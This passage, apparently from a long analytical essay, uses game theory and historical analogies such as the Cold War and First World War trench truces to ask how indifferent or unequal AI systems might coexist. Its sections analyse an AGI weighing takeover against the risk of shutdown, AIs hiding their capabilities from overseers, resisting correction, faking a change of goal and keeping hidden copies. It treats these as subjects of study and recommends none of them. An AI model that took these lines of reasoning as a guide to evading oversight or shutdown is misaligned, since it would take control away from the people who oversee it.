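One objection is that very unequal partnerships often last in nature, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that they last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential part of its work. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domesticated animals survive on their owners' terms, which resembles surrender more than neutral coexistence.

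### When both parties are AI systems

Neutral AI systems supply each other with nothing, so neither depends on the other from the start. Mohseni treats a relationship that rests only on the threat of damage as less than mutualism, because the AI would do better without people. Between unequal AI systems that are indifferent to each other, however, a relationship based on that threat is the only kind available unless an outside party or a built-in rule restrains the stronger system.

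In neutral coexistence, the share at stake also changes to whatever the weaker system already holds. People can live well on 5 per cent because AI has made their resources more productive. But a cable-maker that ignores its neighbour does not make that neighbour's kilns more productive, and a tile-maker that wants as many tiles as possible would not be satisfied with a comfortable minimum. If the weaker system holds half the plain, the stronger one will leave it all of that only if a war would use up or destroy more than half of what the whole plain could produce. If it holds 5 per cent, losses slightly above 5 per cent are enough. A system that has fallen behind is therefore in more danger if it holds a larger share.

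Other differences favour peace. Mohseni points out that people may want to keep the ability to correct an AI, and that an AI with its own goal will resist correction unless it cares enough about those people. The tile-maker has no wish to correct the cable-maker, so they don't have this source of conflict. The weaker system can also improve. The damage it could do has to grow about as fast as its neighbour's output, but its own output can stay lower.

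Secrecy is a problem in both cases. Mohseni considers people who would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable, but who let systems run when they can't tell. If hiding is easy, every highly capable AI hides its ability, including those that care about people, so concealment isn't evidence of bad intent. Similarly, a cable-maker that expects its neighbour to attack on learning of an upgrade has reason to conceal the upgrade, even if it plans only to make cable.

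### Too weak to be worth attacking

Weakness might also protect the weaker party. Barnett (2024) defends this view in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Barnett observes that hunter-gatherers almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have reason to oppose them. Because they don't have that power, hardly anyone opposes them. Similarly, as humans lose influence over a world run by AI, they would become easier to destroy, but AIs would have less reason to destroy them.

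This is a good answer to the fear that a strong system would attack a weak one for safety, but a weaker answer to the fear that the strong system would want what the weak one has. Barnett anticipates this problem, noting that people kill wild animals by clearing forests even when the animals threaten nobody. He expects people to fare better than wild animals for three reasons. People can negotiate and make agreements, they may be able to enhance their own abilities, and AI systems may adopt norms that protect weaker agents because each system expects to be weaker itself one day.

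All three reasons could apply to an AI system that has fallen behind. It can communicate with the stronger system, and it may find upgrading easier than people would. The argument about norms is the most relevant to neutral coexistence because it requires neither trade nor affection. But it works only if the strongest system expects others to overtake it and believes that how it behaves now will affect how they treat it later. A system that could prevent any rival from catching up would not expect to be overtaken.

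Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing when bargaining fails if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what they hold. But people can lose a great deal without a war if an AI outbids them for land, energy and materials, which an AI with insatiable goals would want. Two makers that share a plain and a power grid are in the same position. Barnett's argument therefore applies only to a neighbour that holds nothing the stronger system could use.

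### Attacking to remove a threat

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* studies the opposite case, in which the stronger party has only a threat to fear. An AGI earns 1 unit per step, and in each step people permanently shut it down with probability p. At any time, it can take over at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. With a discount factor δ, the two choices are worth

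peace: 1 / (1 − δ(1 − p))

takeover: δ / (1 − δ) − C.

With δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, peace is worth 50.25 units to the AGI and takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AGI loses by taking over. It therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75. With δ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it takes over only if C is less than about 3.7.

In this model, peace is an equilibrium only if takeover would leave the AGI worse off. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for people and the AGI to attack each other, because each side would rather attack than wait if it expects the other to attack.

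In this model, the AGI would attack only out of fear. If p is zero, peace has a payoff of 100 and takeover at most 99, so the AGI wouldn't attack even if attacking carried no penalty. The model leaves out any gain from seizing resources, which was the danger in Mohseni's model. It also relies on several assumptions that matter for two AI systems.

The original model assumes that takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends in shutdown. With δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk, an attempt that uses up no resources is still worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 51 per cent. If the attempt uses up 20 units, the threshold is 71 per cent. So a moderately stronger system might stay at peace where the original model predicts an attack.

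**The risk of shutdown is fixed.** If people could credibly reduce it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, peace would be worth about 91, and the AGI would give up at most 8 units to take over instead of 48.75. So a weaker party can become safer by becoming less threatening. This seems to conflict with Mohseni's advice that people should preserve their ability to inflict losses on AI. The two are compatible if the weaker party can retaliate but can't strike first, because retaliation raises C without raising p. But many tools suited to retaliation, such as a hidden way into the other system's software, would work equally well for a first strike.

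The model does not let the two sides bargain, even when the AGI would prefer a reliable promise to a takeover. If a takeover reduces the AGI's payoff by 20 units, the AGI values it at 79, whereas a reliable promise to cut the risk to 0.1 per cent is worth 91.

**People trust the AGI because it is useful.** As noted earlier, neutral neighbours have no such reason to hold back.

Peace in the model also requires each side to know the other's incentives, which may be hard to check. The paper notes that planning with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Particular systems could still be much easier to assess, especially those designed to be easy to inspect.

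The paper only conjectures that, among several AGIs, a single system with reason to seize power could draw all the others into conflict. The balance-of-power models in the previous section suggest otherwise, because in them the states that would suffer from one state's victory join to prevent it. Whether an attack would benefit the attacker therefore depends partly on who would help the victim.

### Rules in place of shared values

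People with different values often live peacefully under the same law, and perhaps AI systems could too. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a law acceptable to all parties matters more than whether AI has the right values. Hanson compares choosing a future with vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If AI systems used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live on what they owned.

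A strong system might respect a weak neighbour's property if making an exception would weaken the rules that protect its own property from other strong systems. If there were only two systems, the stronger one would have no such reason.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that existing law makes conflict between people and AGI more likely because it treats an AI system as its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system therefore has reason to resist, which gives the owner more reason to shut it down. The paper's basic model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to attack. It is like the three-action game at t = 5 with the option of cooperating removed.

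The legal counterpart of neutral coexistence would be a right to be left alone. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such rights, including a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, probably wouldn't keep the peace, because people can't credibly promise to honour them as AI becomes more capable. These rights also help one side roughly as much as they hurt the other, so whether they make peace possible depends heavily on payoffs that nobody knows in advance. A contract not to attack would be hard to enforce, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Imposing duties on AI systems and threatening to punish violations wouldn't help either, since a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

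One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts can then enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery, that leave both sides better off. The prospect of many more bargains can make peace more valuable to each side than attacking. Property also gives a system something to lose, so fines and other penalties begin to deter it.

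This proposal relies on trade to keep the peace, so it goes beyond neutral coexistence. Parts of it could still work without trade. With property rights and a right to sue, the tile-maker could claim compensation when the cable-maker diverted its electricity, and the two could settle small disputes before they became reasons for war. But without trade, the stronger system would have less to lose by breaking the law. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. The proposal therefore helps least when one side is far more powerful than the other.

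Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that rational agents would agree on one set of values if they talked for long enough. They treat disagreement as permanent and compare society to a patchwork quilt, held together by conventions, norms and institutions. Opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws without sharing values. People may obey a law they dislike because they accept the process, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it.

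Their "appropriateness framework" applies this to AI. AI systems would take account of their setting, communities would shape the rules for the systems they use, and feedback would keep adjusting the systems' behaviour. Several overlapping authorities would share control, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

Traffic law, one of the examples Leibo and colleagues use, is close to neutral coexistence. Drivers want the same stretch of road, have no interest in each other's destinations, and mostly stay out of each other's way. But a driver who swerves into oncoming traffic will probably get hurt, whereas a system strong enough to force out its neighbour might gain by doing so. Leibo and colleagues expect powerful agents to seek more power, and they want institutions to stop any one of them from becoming dominant enough to threaten the whole. Their approach could help prevent an extreme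 gap in power, but it would help less once one system can ignore every authority.

### Who enforces the rules

Barnett gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it could own property, it would do better to make or buy paperclips than to steal them, because a conviction could lead to imprisonment or deactivation and stop it from getting more. Byrnes replies that it would do better still by owning property and also committing any crime it could get away with. He argues that most people never seriously look for profitable crimes, because they care about fitting in, and that this is why societies can find enough honest police officers, judges and soldiers to control the few who don't care. If nearly every agent were ruthless, the enforcers would be too, and the rules would need to be backed by force that worked even against the enforcers.

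Barnett thinks Byrnes gives too much weight to human nature. He says that property and contract law spread because they helped people coordinate, and that rational AI systems with similar problems should adopt similar solutions. That is plausible for systems of comparable strength, but a system that can take what it wants without serious resistance doesn't have the problem that property law solved. Byrnes also warns that AI systems might solve their coordination problems by agreeing to take what people own. Several strong systems could do the same to a weak one.

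In Mohseni's model of selection, some AI variants leave people a share of resources and others keep everything, and variants that keep more spread faster. The same arithmetic shows how much enforcement a rule against taking from neighbours would need. Suppose obeying the rule means forgoing 5 per cent of resources. If monitors catch 20 per cent of violators and confiscate 20 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is only 4 per cent, so violators spread. If monitors catch 30 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 6 per cent, and a small number of violators can't spread.

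The result also depends on whether the monitors come from the population they watch. If they do, some of them are violators, and detection gets worse as violators multiply. Suppose monitors would catch 40 per cent of violators if all the monitors were honest, and confiscate half of what those violators hold. The rule then survives only while violators make up less than 75 per cent of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

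Mohseni argues that if a law still binds an AI after people have lost all leverage over it, something must be enforcing that law. The enforcer could be another AI, in which case people depend on how much that AI cares about them, or a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

People could also police the border between two AI systems. They would have their own reasons to prevent a destructive fight, even if they didn't care about tiles or cable, and they could use their control over electricity and chips to punish violators. This would work only while neither system could overpower people or manage without those supplies.

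A constraint inside the stronger system, such as the earlier rule against seizing what others hold, could last longer if developers could make it survive later upgrades. It would be easier to add early, because a system that is already far stronger has little reason to accept new limits. Mohseni likewise advises securing AI's commitments to people while people can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI, because later commitments will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

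## Whether non-aggression would give way to trade or merged goals

Two systems that can enforce a border between them might also be able to enforce a contract. In the three-action game of the first section, agents that ignore each other get 3 each and agents that cooperate get 4 each. If both systems would gain by cooperating, neutral coexistence could be a stage on the way to cooperation.

### What indifferent agents can gain from trade

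*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the gains from trade as the most a buyer would pay minus the least a seller would accept. If the cable-maker would pay up to 10 units of electricity for a load of iron ore and the tile-maker would accept as little as 7, the gain is 3 and any price from 7 to 10 suits both. If the tile-maker wants at least 12, no price suits both, and the rational outcome is no deal.

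Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that compromise benefits even an agent that gives no weight to what others want. In his example, two factions divide up space. One needs planets for their iron and carbon and the other needs stars for energy, so each gains by giving up what it needs less.

The two systems could strike a similar bargain on the plain if the cable-maker's half is rich in clay and the tile-maker's half is rich in ore. In this example, each has 100 units of power a month.

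| | Cable from one unit of power | Tiles from one unit of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Cable-maker's half** | 1 coil | 2 loads |
| **Tile-maker's half** | 2 coils | 1 load |

If they ignore each other, the cable-maker gets 100 coils and the tile-maker 100 loads. If each makes the other's product and they swap everything, the cable-maker gets 200 coils and the tile-maker 200 loads. The gain depends on the two halves having different ratios of loads to coils. Trade would still benefit both if the cable-maker's half were ten times as productive in both goods, but not if both halves could make two loads in place of each coil.

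Against this gain stands the cost of making sure the neighbour delivers. Suppose a unit of power yields 1 of an agent's own product or 1 + z of its neighbour's, and each agent spends a fraction c of its output on checking the other. If there is still a probability f that the neighbour sends nothing, trading beats ignoring only when

(1 + z)(1 − c)(1 − f) > 1.

| Output spent on checking | Chance that the neighbour sends nothing | Ignoring is better if the gain z is below |
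|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0 | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 32% |
| 50% | 0 | 100% |

In the example the gain z is 100 per cent, so ignoring each other would be better than trading only if checking used up more than half of all output. With a gain of 5 per cent, even modest checking would make trade pointless. Only the extra checking that trade requires counts, because neighbours in an armed peace already watch each other.

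They could also trade in monthly instalments and stop after the first missed delivery. An agent that cheats receives its partner's delivery and keeps its own product, for a total of 2 + z that month, but gets only 1 a month afterwards. Honest trade is at least as good if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + z). This threshold is 0.5 when the gain z is 100 per cent and about 0.95 when it is 5 per cent, so the threat to stop trading deters cheating much better when the gains are large.

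Agents may forgo trade even when it offers a large gain. In an example from *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), a person would get a reward of 100 by buying from an AI system and only 5 by buying from another person. The buyer still chooses the other person, who would use the payment to buy something from them in return, whereas the AI system would spend it on itself. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) derives a similar equilibrium in which two groups buy only from their own members. Two producers that swap goods directly avoid this problem because each provides goods in exchange for the other's.

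### The value handshake

A more ambitious deal is a "value handshake", in which two agents with different goals replace themselves with a successor that pursues a weighted mix of both, removing the need for later deals. In Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war with probability 0.6, so they rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Unlike dividing the universe, merging lets them use every resource where it works best without trading, and it unites them against any third party.

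*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) had already compared this choice to one that companies face. Merging lets companies avoid much of the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but they then have to keep managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Two AI systems could avoid both problems by checking once, during construction, that their successor had the agreed goal. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Oesterheld reaches the related conclusion that civilisations too far apart to interact should all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals to get the full gains from trade.

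Merging could benefit both systems even if they have nothing to trade, because a single agent needs no defences against itself. In the earlier example of armed peace, each system spent 10 per cent of its income on arms in every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanently ending that spending is worth one period's income to each system.

However, a fixed weight doesn't guarantee a fixed share. Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 × coils + 0.4 × loads. On the clay-rich half, a unit of power adds 0.6 as cable or 0.8 as tiles, so the successor makes tiles there and cable on the other half. The result is 200 of each, the same as under trade. If an invention then doubles the cable from every unit of power, cable adds 1.2 even on the clay-rich half, and the successor makes 600 coils and no tiles. A tile-maker that had stayed independent could still have fired 100 loads. The tile-maker would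 therefore want a guaranteed minimum, or a formula in which each further coil counts for less, which the two systems would also have to negotiate.

Differences in belief complicate the formula further. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties have the same beliefs, any plan that can't be improved for one without hurting the other maximises some fixed weighted sum of their goals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this fails when the parties' beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. A robot that always weights them equally cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

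A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that second plan. It has to give more weight to whoever predicts better, so after seeing a red cake, a robot that began with equal weights would weight Alice and Bob 90 to 10. A successor built on this principle would gradually make fewer tiles and more cable if the cable-maker's forecasts kept coming true. Both makers would agree to this beforehand, each expecting to be right, but one of them could end up with very little.

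### Whether either side could trust a merger

Dai thinks checking a new AI as it is built is much easier than proving what code an existing one is running. Two AIs could agree on a design for a joint successor, build it at a site both monitor, gradually hand over their resources to it, and then shut down. The shutdown is the weakest step, because an AI that kept a hidden copy of itself running could later attack a successor that no longer expected an enemy.

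There is a more general case for optimism about cooperation. An AI that improves itself needs confidence that its successor will serve its goal, even though it can't predict everything a more capable agent will do. It needs the same kind of confidence to rely on a neighbouring AI. If these are the same problem, a system that has safely redesigned itself many times already has much of what it needs to cooperate. Rational agents also have a strong motive to look for a way to cooperate, because war and arms are wasteful.

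But an agent can inspect its own successor more thoroughly than it can inspect a neighbour, because it has the successor's code and can run it in a sealed test environment first. A neighbour can show code that it doesn't run, and a neighbour that is clever enough to prove its good faith may also be able to fake the proof. Joint construction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the makers still have to compare their strengths to decide how much weight each goal gets. A shared motive also doesn't ensure that they find a method before the peace breaks down.

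Many AI systems may have no explicit goal that could be merged with another's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that revealing utility functions or source code suits only narrow kinds of agents. It proposes that systems based on language models make commitments about their values, covering both the norms they follow and the outcomes they want. It leaves open how to stop a system from falsely claiming to hold such values.

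*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) includes a fictional scenario with an arrangement halfway between neutral coexistence and merged goals. Three AI systems keep their separate goals, divide space 50-25-25, and design a fourth AI to enforce the division. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power to keep the deal enforceable, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the enforcer. Even then, the three aren't entirely sure that the enforcer has the goal they intended. The arrangement is closer to neutral coexistence than a merger would be, because each system afterwards pursues its own goal in its own territory.

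Distance makes a deal harder to verify. Tomasik points out that inspectors sent to another galaxy would depend on their hosts not to destroy them. He suggests that every region contain a balance of factions, which could check each other locally. The factions would have to give up separation to verify the deal.

### Reasons to stop at non-aggression

Being open to inspection can be dangerous. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it loses the castle half the time, because the attacker can infer weakness even from its silence. An AI known to be capable of lying always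 suffers a raid, since the attacker learns nothing from its claims. If a raid causes a loss of 10 and destruction a loss of 100, the AI that can't lie loses 50 on average and the one that can loses 10. Conditional disclosure, described earlier, could reduce the danger where it is feasible.

Disclosure can also reduce the gains from trade. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents exchanged two resources, each trying to maximise its own gain. In one market, agents that knew only their own values swapped one unit of each resource. Agents that also knew how the other ranked the resources swapped two of each, which doubled the total gain. When both knew each other's exact values, one agent gave one unit for two, which raised its own gain but lowered the total. So neighbouring systems may do better if they reveal how they rank resources but not the exact values they place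 on them.

Specialising also creates leverage. Suppose the cable-maker dismantles its cable works to make tiles, and rebuilding would take ten months. If the tile-maker then stops delivering, the cable-maker gets no coils for ten months and 100 in each of the next two, or 200 over the year. It would be better off that year accepting 17 coils a month, or 204 in total, than losing its supplier. Its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails, is now far below the 100 coils a month it had when the two ignored each other. It could keep a spare cable works, but maintaining one would use up part of the gain from specialising.

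The makers must also bargain over how to divide the gain. An even swap gives the cable-maker 200 coils and the tile-maker 200 loads, but terms that leave the cable-maker barely above 100 coils could give the tile-maker nearly 250 loads. If both hold out for better terms, they may get no deal, much as in a commitment race. For neutral neighbours that is normally a mild failure, since they go on ignoring each other. It becomes serious if one tries to improve its terms by threatening to break the peace.

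People leave such gains unused too. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control redirect some of the money they spend offsetting each other to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. One reason he suggests is that the less effective side would have to admit its weakness by accepting a ratio other than one to one. These charities could enforce a contract in court, which two AI systems might be unable to do.

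Finally, the systems may have little to trade. If they quickly learned each other's methods, neither would keep an advantage in skill, and they could gain from trade only where their territories contained different resources. If both goals required electricity, and both systems could convert it into what each goal called for at the same rates, neither would gain from trading it.

### Goals that an agent can change

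The cable-maker example has so far assumed a fixed goal. An AI usually has reason to protect its goal, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. Miller and colleagues argue that it may still rewrite its goal to get better treatment from others if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will act towards it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. These conditions probably cover most cases. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal for better treatment. Goals might therefore be least fixed among systems of similar strength, where neutral coexistence is otherwise most plausible.

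In a single round of the three-action game at t = 5, two indifferent agents attack and get 1 each. If both visibly came to value the other's output at slightly more than two thirds of their own, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Both could then get 3, which would leave each better off by its original goal. But an agent that changed alone would do badly. If its neighbour stayed indifferent and attacked, it would prefer not to fight back, because it would value the neighbour's 5 units more than the 1 unit it could save. Each agent would therefore have to make its change depend on the other's.

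An AI's change of goal is at least as hard to verify as a promise. As Miller and colleagues point out, an AI would best serve its old goal if it could convince others that it had changed goals when it hadn't. It could also sincerely adopt a new goal after hiding a program that would later restore the old one. Other agents would know this and trust the change less.

An AI that agrees to change its goal can also end up with one it would originally have rejected. In one example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt an equal mix of the two goals. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under the equal mix, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so both agree. The former paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes, each an improvement by the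 goal it held at the time, and now wants a universe without paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have ruled out in advance any later change that would harm its original goal.

Self-modification could equally strengthen a neutral peace. An AI might give itself a desire for revenge that makes retaliation certain, or an aversion to giving in to blackmail. Neither change requires it to value its neighbour's product, so the cable-maker and the tile-maker could become safer neighbours while their goals stayed as incompatible as before.

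Miller and colleagues expect goals to change most where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each AI would give more and more weight to whatever wins favour with other agents, until the survivors had almost the same goal. They might still be in conflict, because if that goal amounts to "my own survival", each AI is trying to preserve a different agent and they all need the same electricity.

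## How states with opposed ideologies have coexisted

States want to survive, and they need many of the same resources. Yet some with opposed beliefs about how everyone should live have spent decades side by side without fighting. The history of states is the longest record of powerful agents living together with no authority above them, though few were indifferent to each other.

### Coexistence as a doctrine

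The phrase "peaceful coexistence" is best known as the name of a Soviet policy. Lenin had taught that the socialist state and the capitalist powers would eventually fight. In February 1956, Nikita Khrushchev told a congress of the Soviet Communist Party that war was no longer inevitable, because the socialist countries had become strong enough to deter it. Three years later he explained the policy to American readers in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the two sides to neighbours, who don't have to like or visit each other but have to find some way of living next door if neither will move away.

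Khrushchev's comparison is close to neutral coexistence, but the doctrine of peaceful coexistence was not neutral. The party's 1961 programme described it as a form of class struggle. Khrushchev expected socialism to win by producing more than capitalism, and he promised to support "wars of national liberation" in the colonies. Soviet leaders still wanted a world without capitalism, though they had given up great-power war as a means of achieving it. They were hostile to the rival system in the sense defined in the first section, and coexisted with it largely because a nuclear war would have ruined both.

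China and India set out more neutral terms in April 1954, in an agreement on trade between India and Tibet, which China had annexed. These Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence were respect for each other's territory and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence itself. Two agents that wanted nothing from each other could accept all of these terms except mutual benefit.

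In their 1954 agreement, China and India promised to respect each other's territory, but the agreement did not say where their border ran. It lapsed in June 1962, and in October the two countries went to war over the border. Such a promise does little when the two sides disagree about whose territory it is. Two AI systems that promised to leave each other's processors alone would have the same difficulty if both claimed the same data centre.

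The principles also helped China win diplomatic support from newly independent states and isolate the rival government in Taiwan. China wrote them into its constitution in 1982.

### Shared rules without a shared way of life

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, asked in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) how states can keep order when they don't agree on how people should live. He distinguished a system of states, whose members only have to take each other into account, from a society of states, whose members also consider themselves bound by common rules and help run common institutions, such as diplomacy and international law. He thought every society needs some security against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises, and some stability in who owns what.

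A communist government and a capitalist one can share these values while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Bull observed that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept up diplomatic relations, recognised each other's sovereignty and stayed in the United Nations. The cable-maker and the tile-maker could likewise want stable possession without caring about each other's product.

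However, Bull's order includes war, which he counted among the institutions of international society because states used it to enforce rules and to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. He also placed the survival of the society above the independence of any one member. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves by dividing up Poland. A weaker AI system could lose its independence in a similar way under rules that worked well for the stronger ones.

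### The security dilemma

Even states that are content with what they have can frighten each other, which is the security dilemma mentioned earlier. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted such states with a householder, who can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built its own fleet before 1914, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. They often overlooked that German trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

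A state can expand to protect what it already holds. It tries to control the surrounding land, and then has to protect that land too. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that the "gateways of India" he had to guard kept getting further from India. Similarly, a cable-maker with no interest in the tile-maker's land could take over the substation that supplies its own power, then the line that feeds the substation.

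The dilemma is worse the more a peaceful state would lose if another attacked it. In the first section's game at t = 2, an agent attacked while at peace gets 0, and it does better by ignoring its neighbour only if it thinks the chance of attack is below one half. If its works are hard to destroy and it would still get 0.5, that limit rises to two thirds. If the attack would also ruin its future and leave it with −2, the limit falls to one quarter. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

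Jervis argues that losing sovereignty, the greatest loss a state can suffer, matters less when the conqueror has a similar ideology or culture. Extreme differences in values therefore make conflict worse, even if neither side wishes the other harm. By this reasoning, the dilemma would be most severe between AI systems with incompatible goals, because nothing the cable-maker seized would ever be used to make tiles again.

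Jervis thought the safest arrangement was one in which a state could survive being cheated but would still lose heavily from a long breakdown in relations. The prospect of that loss would discourage it from using its safety to threaten others. An AI system with hidden copies of itself but only one set of factories would be in roughly that position.

### The Cold War in Europe

From 1949 to 1989, two hostile alliances faced each other across central Europe and never fought there. The line between them ran mostly where their armies had met in 1945, or where the victors had agreed to divide Germany. It was easy to see, though few thought it just, and by the mid-1950s large forces stood on both sides.

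In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that the superpowers also followed unwritten rules. They respected each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct combat, and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. They preferred awkward arrangements that both understood to tidier but less predictable ones, and neither tried to overthrow the other's leadership. Respecting spheres of influence was hard on the people living in them. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Western governments protested but sent no troops.

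West Berlin was an awkward arrangement, a Western outpost well inside Soviet-occupied eastern Germany. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut its road, rail and canal links. The Western powers flew in supplies rather than try to force a convoy through. A convoy would have left Soviet soldiers to choose between giving way and firing, whereas Soviet commanders could stop the airlift only by shooting down unarmed planes. They did not shoot the planes down, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

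The second Berlin crisis began in 1958, when Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave the city. By 1961 roughly three million people had left East Germany, many through Berlin, and in August the East German government closed the border and began building the Wall. In October, after a dispute over whether border guards could check American officials' papers, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range for about sixteen hours. Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged through a private channel for both sides to pull back. The Wall was brutal, but it removed the main reason for the crisis, and Western leaders accepted it. The Cuban missile crisis a year later ended partly because Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

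The two blocs mostly respected the line dividing Europe for some 25 years before they formally accepted it, which suggests that neighbours can begin to coexist without a treaty. In the early 1970s, the two German states agreed to deal with each other, and the four occupying powers settled the rules for access to Berlin. Thirty-five states then signed the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which declared Europe's frontiers inviolable.

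The peace could also have ended by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was at fault. That November some Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how dangerous the November alert was.

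Forty years without a war is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If the risk of war had been a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through all forty years without one would have been 45 per cent. At a constant 5 per cent, the chance would still have been 13 per cent. The record can rule out only constant yearly risks above about 7 per cent with much confidence.

The Cold War blocs coexisted neutrally only in the narrow sense that their armies stayed apart. They broadcast propaganda to each other's citizens and armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan, and American troops fought Soviet allies in Korea and Vietnam. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars safer to start, an idea now known as the stability–instability paradox. AI systems deterred from attacking each other's main sites might similarly fight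 over minor ones.

Keeping the peace also took a large share of national output. American military spending fell from about 14 per cent of output in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s, so the 10 per cent in the earlier example of armed peace is within a realistic range. The confrontation ended when Mikhail Gorbachev's government changed its aims and the Soviet Union then broke up.

### Live and let live in the trenches

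During the First World War, opposing soldiers often arranged not to kill each other, despite their orders. Tony Ashworth (1980), in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, reconstructed these truces from diaries, letters and memoirs covering nearly every British division. Robert Axelrod (1984) used them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* as an example of peace between enemies who did not trust each other and had little chance to negotiate.

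Many truces began with food. Both sides brought up rations after dark and ate at about the same times. Each could have shelled the other's supply parties, but it would soon have gone hungry as well. The quiet spread to other hours and to bad weather. Commanders expected to hear firing, so gunners shelled the same spot at the same time each day, which gave the men opposite time to stay clear. Snipers showed their accuracy by hitting a mark on a wall again and again. In one French sector, the troops fired two shots for every one they received, but never fired first.

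These conditions closely match those that kept the peace in the repeated game. The front barely moved, so the same units faced each other for days or weeks. Neither side could destroy the other in a single attack, and both could retaliate at any time. Battalions rotated out of the line, which should have tempted departing soldiers to break the truce on their last day. But Axelrod found that they often explained the local arrangement to their replacements, so it could continue after they left. AI systems that developers replace every few months might need a similar handover.

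Axelrod treated the trenches as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side did better by firing, whatever the other side did. In *Methodology as Ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that a soldier who fired exposed himself to danger and gained almost nothing from killing one more enemy. If he is right, t was below 3 for the soldiers, and ignoring the enemy was an equilibrium even without the threat of retaliation. The truces would then show that people avoid pointless risks, but would be weaker evidence on whether repetition can restrain an agent that stands to gain from attacking.

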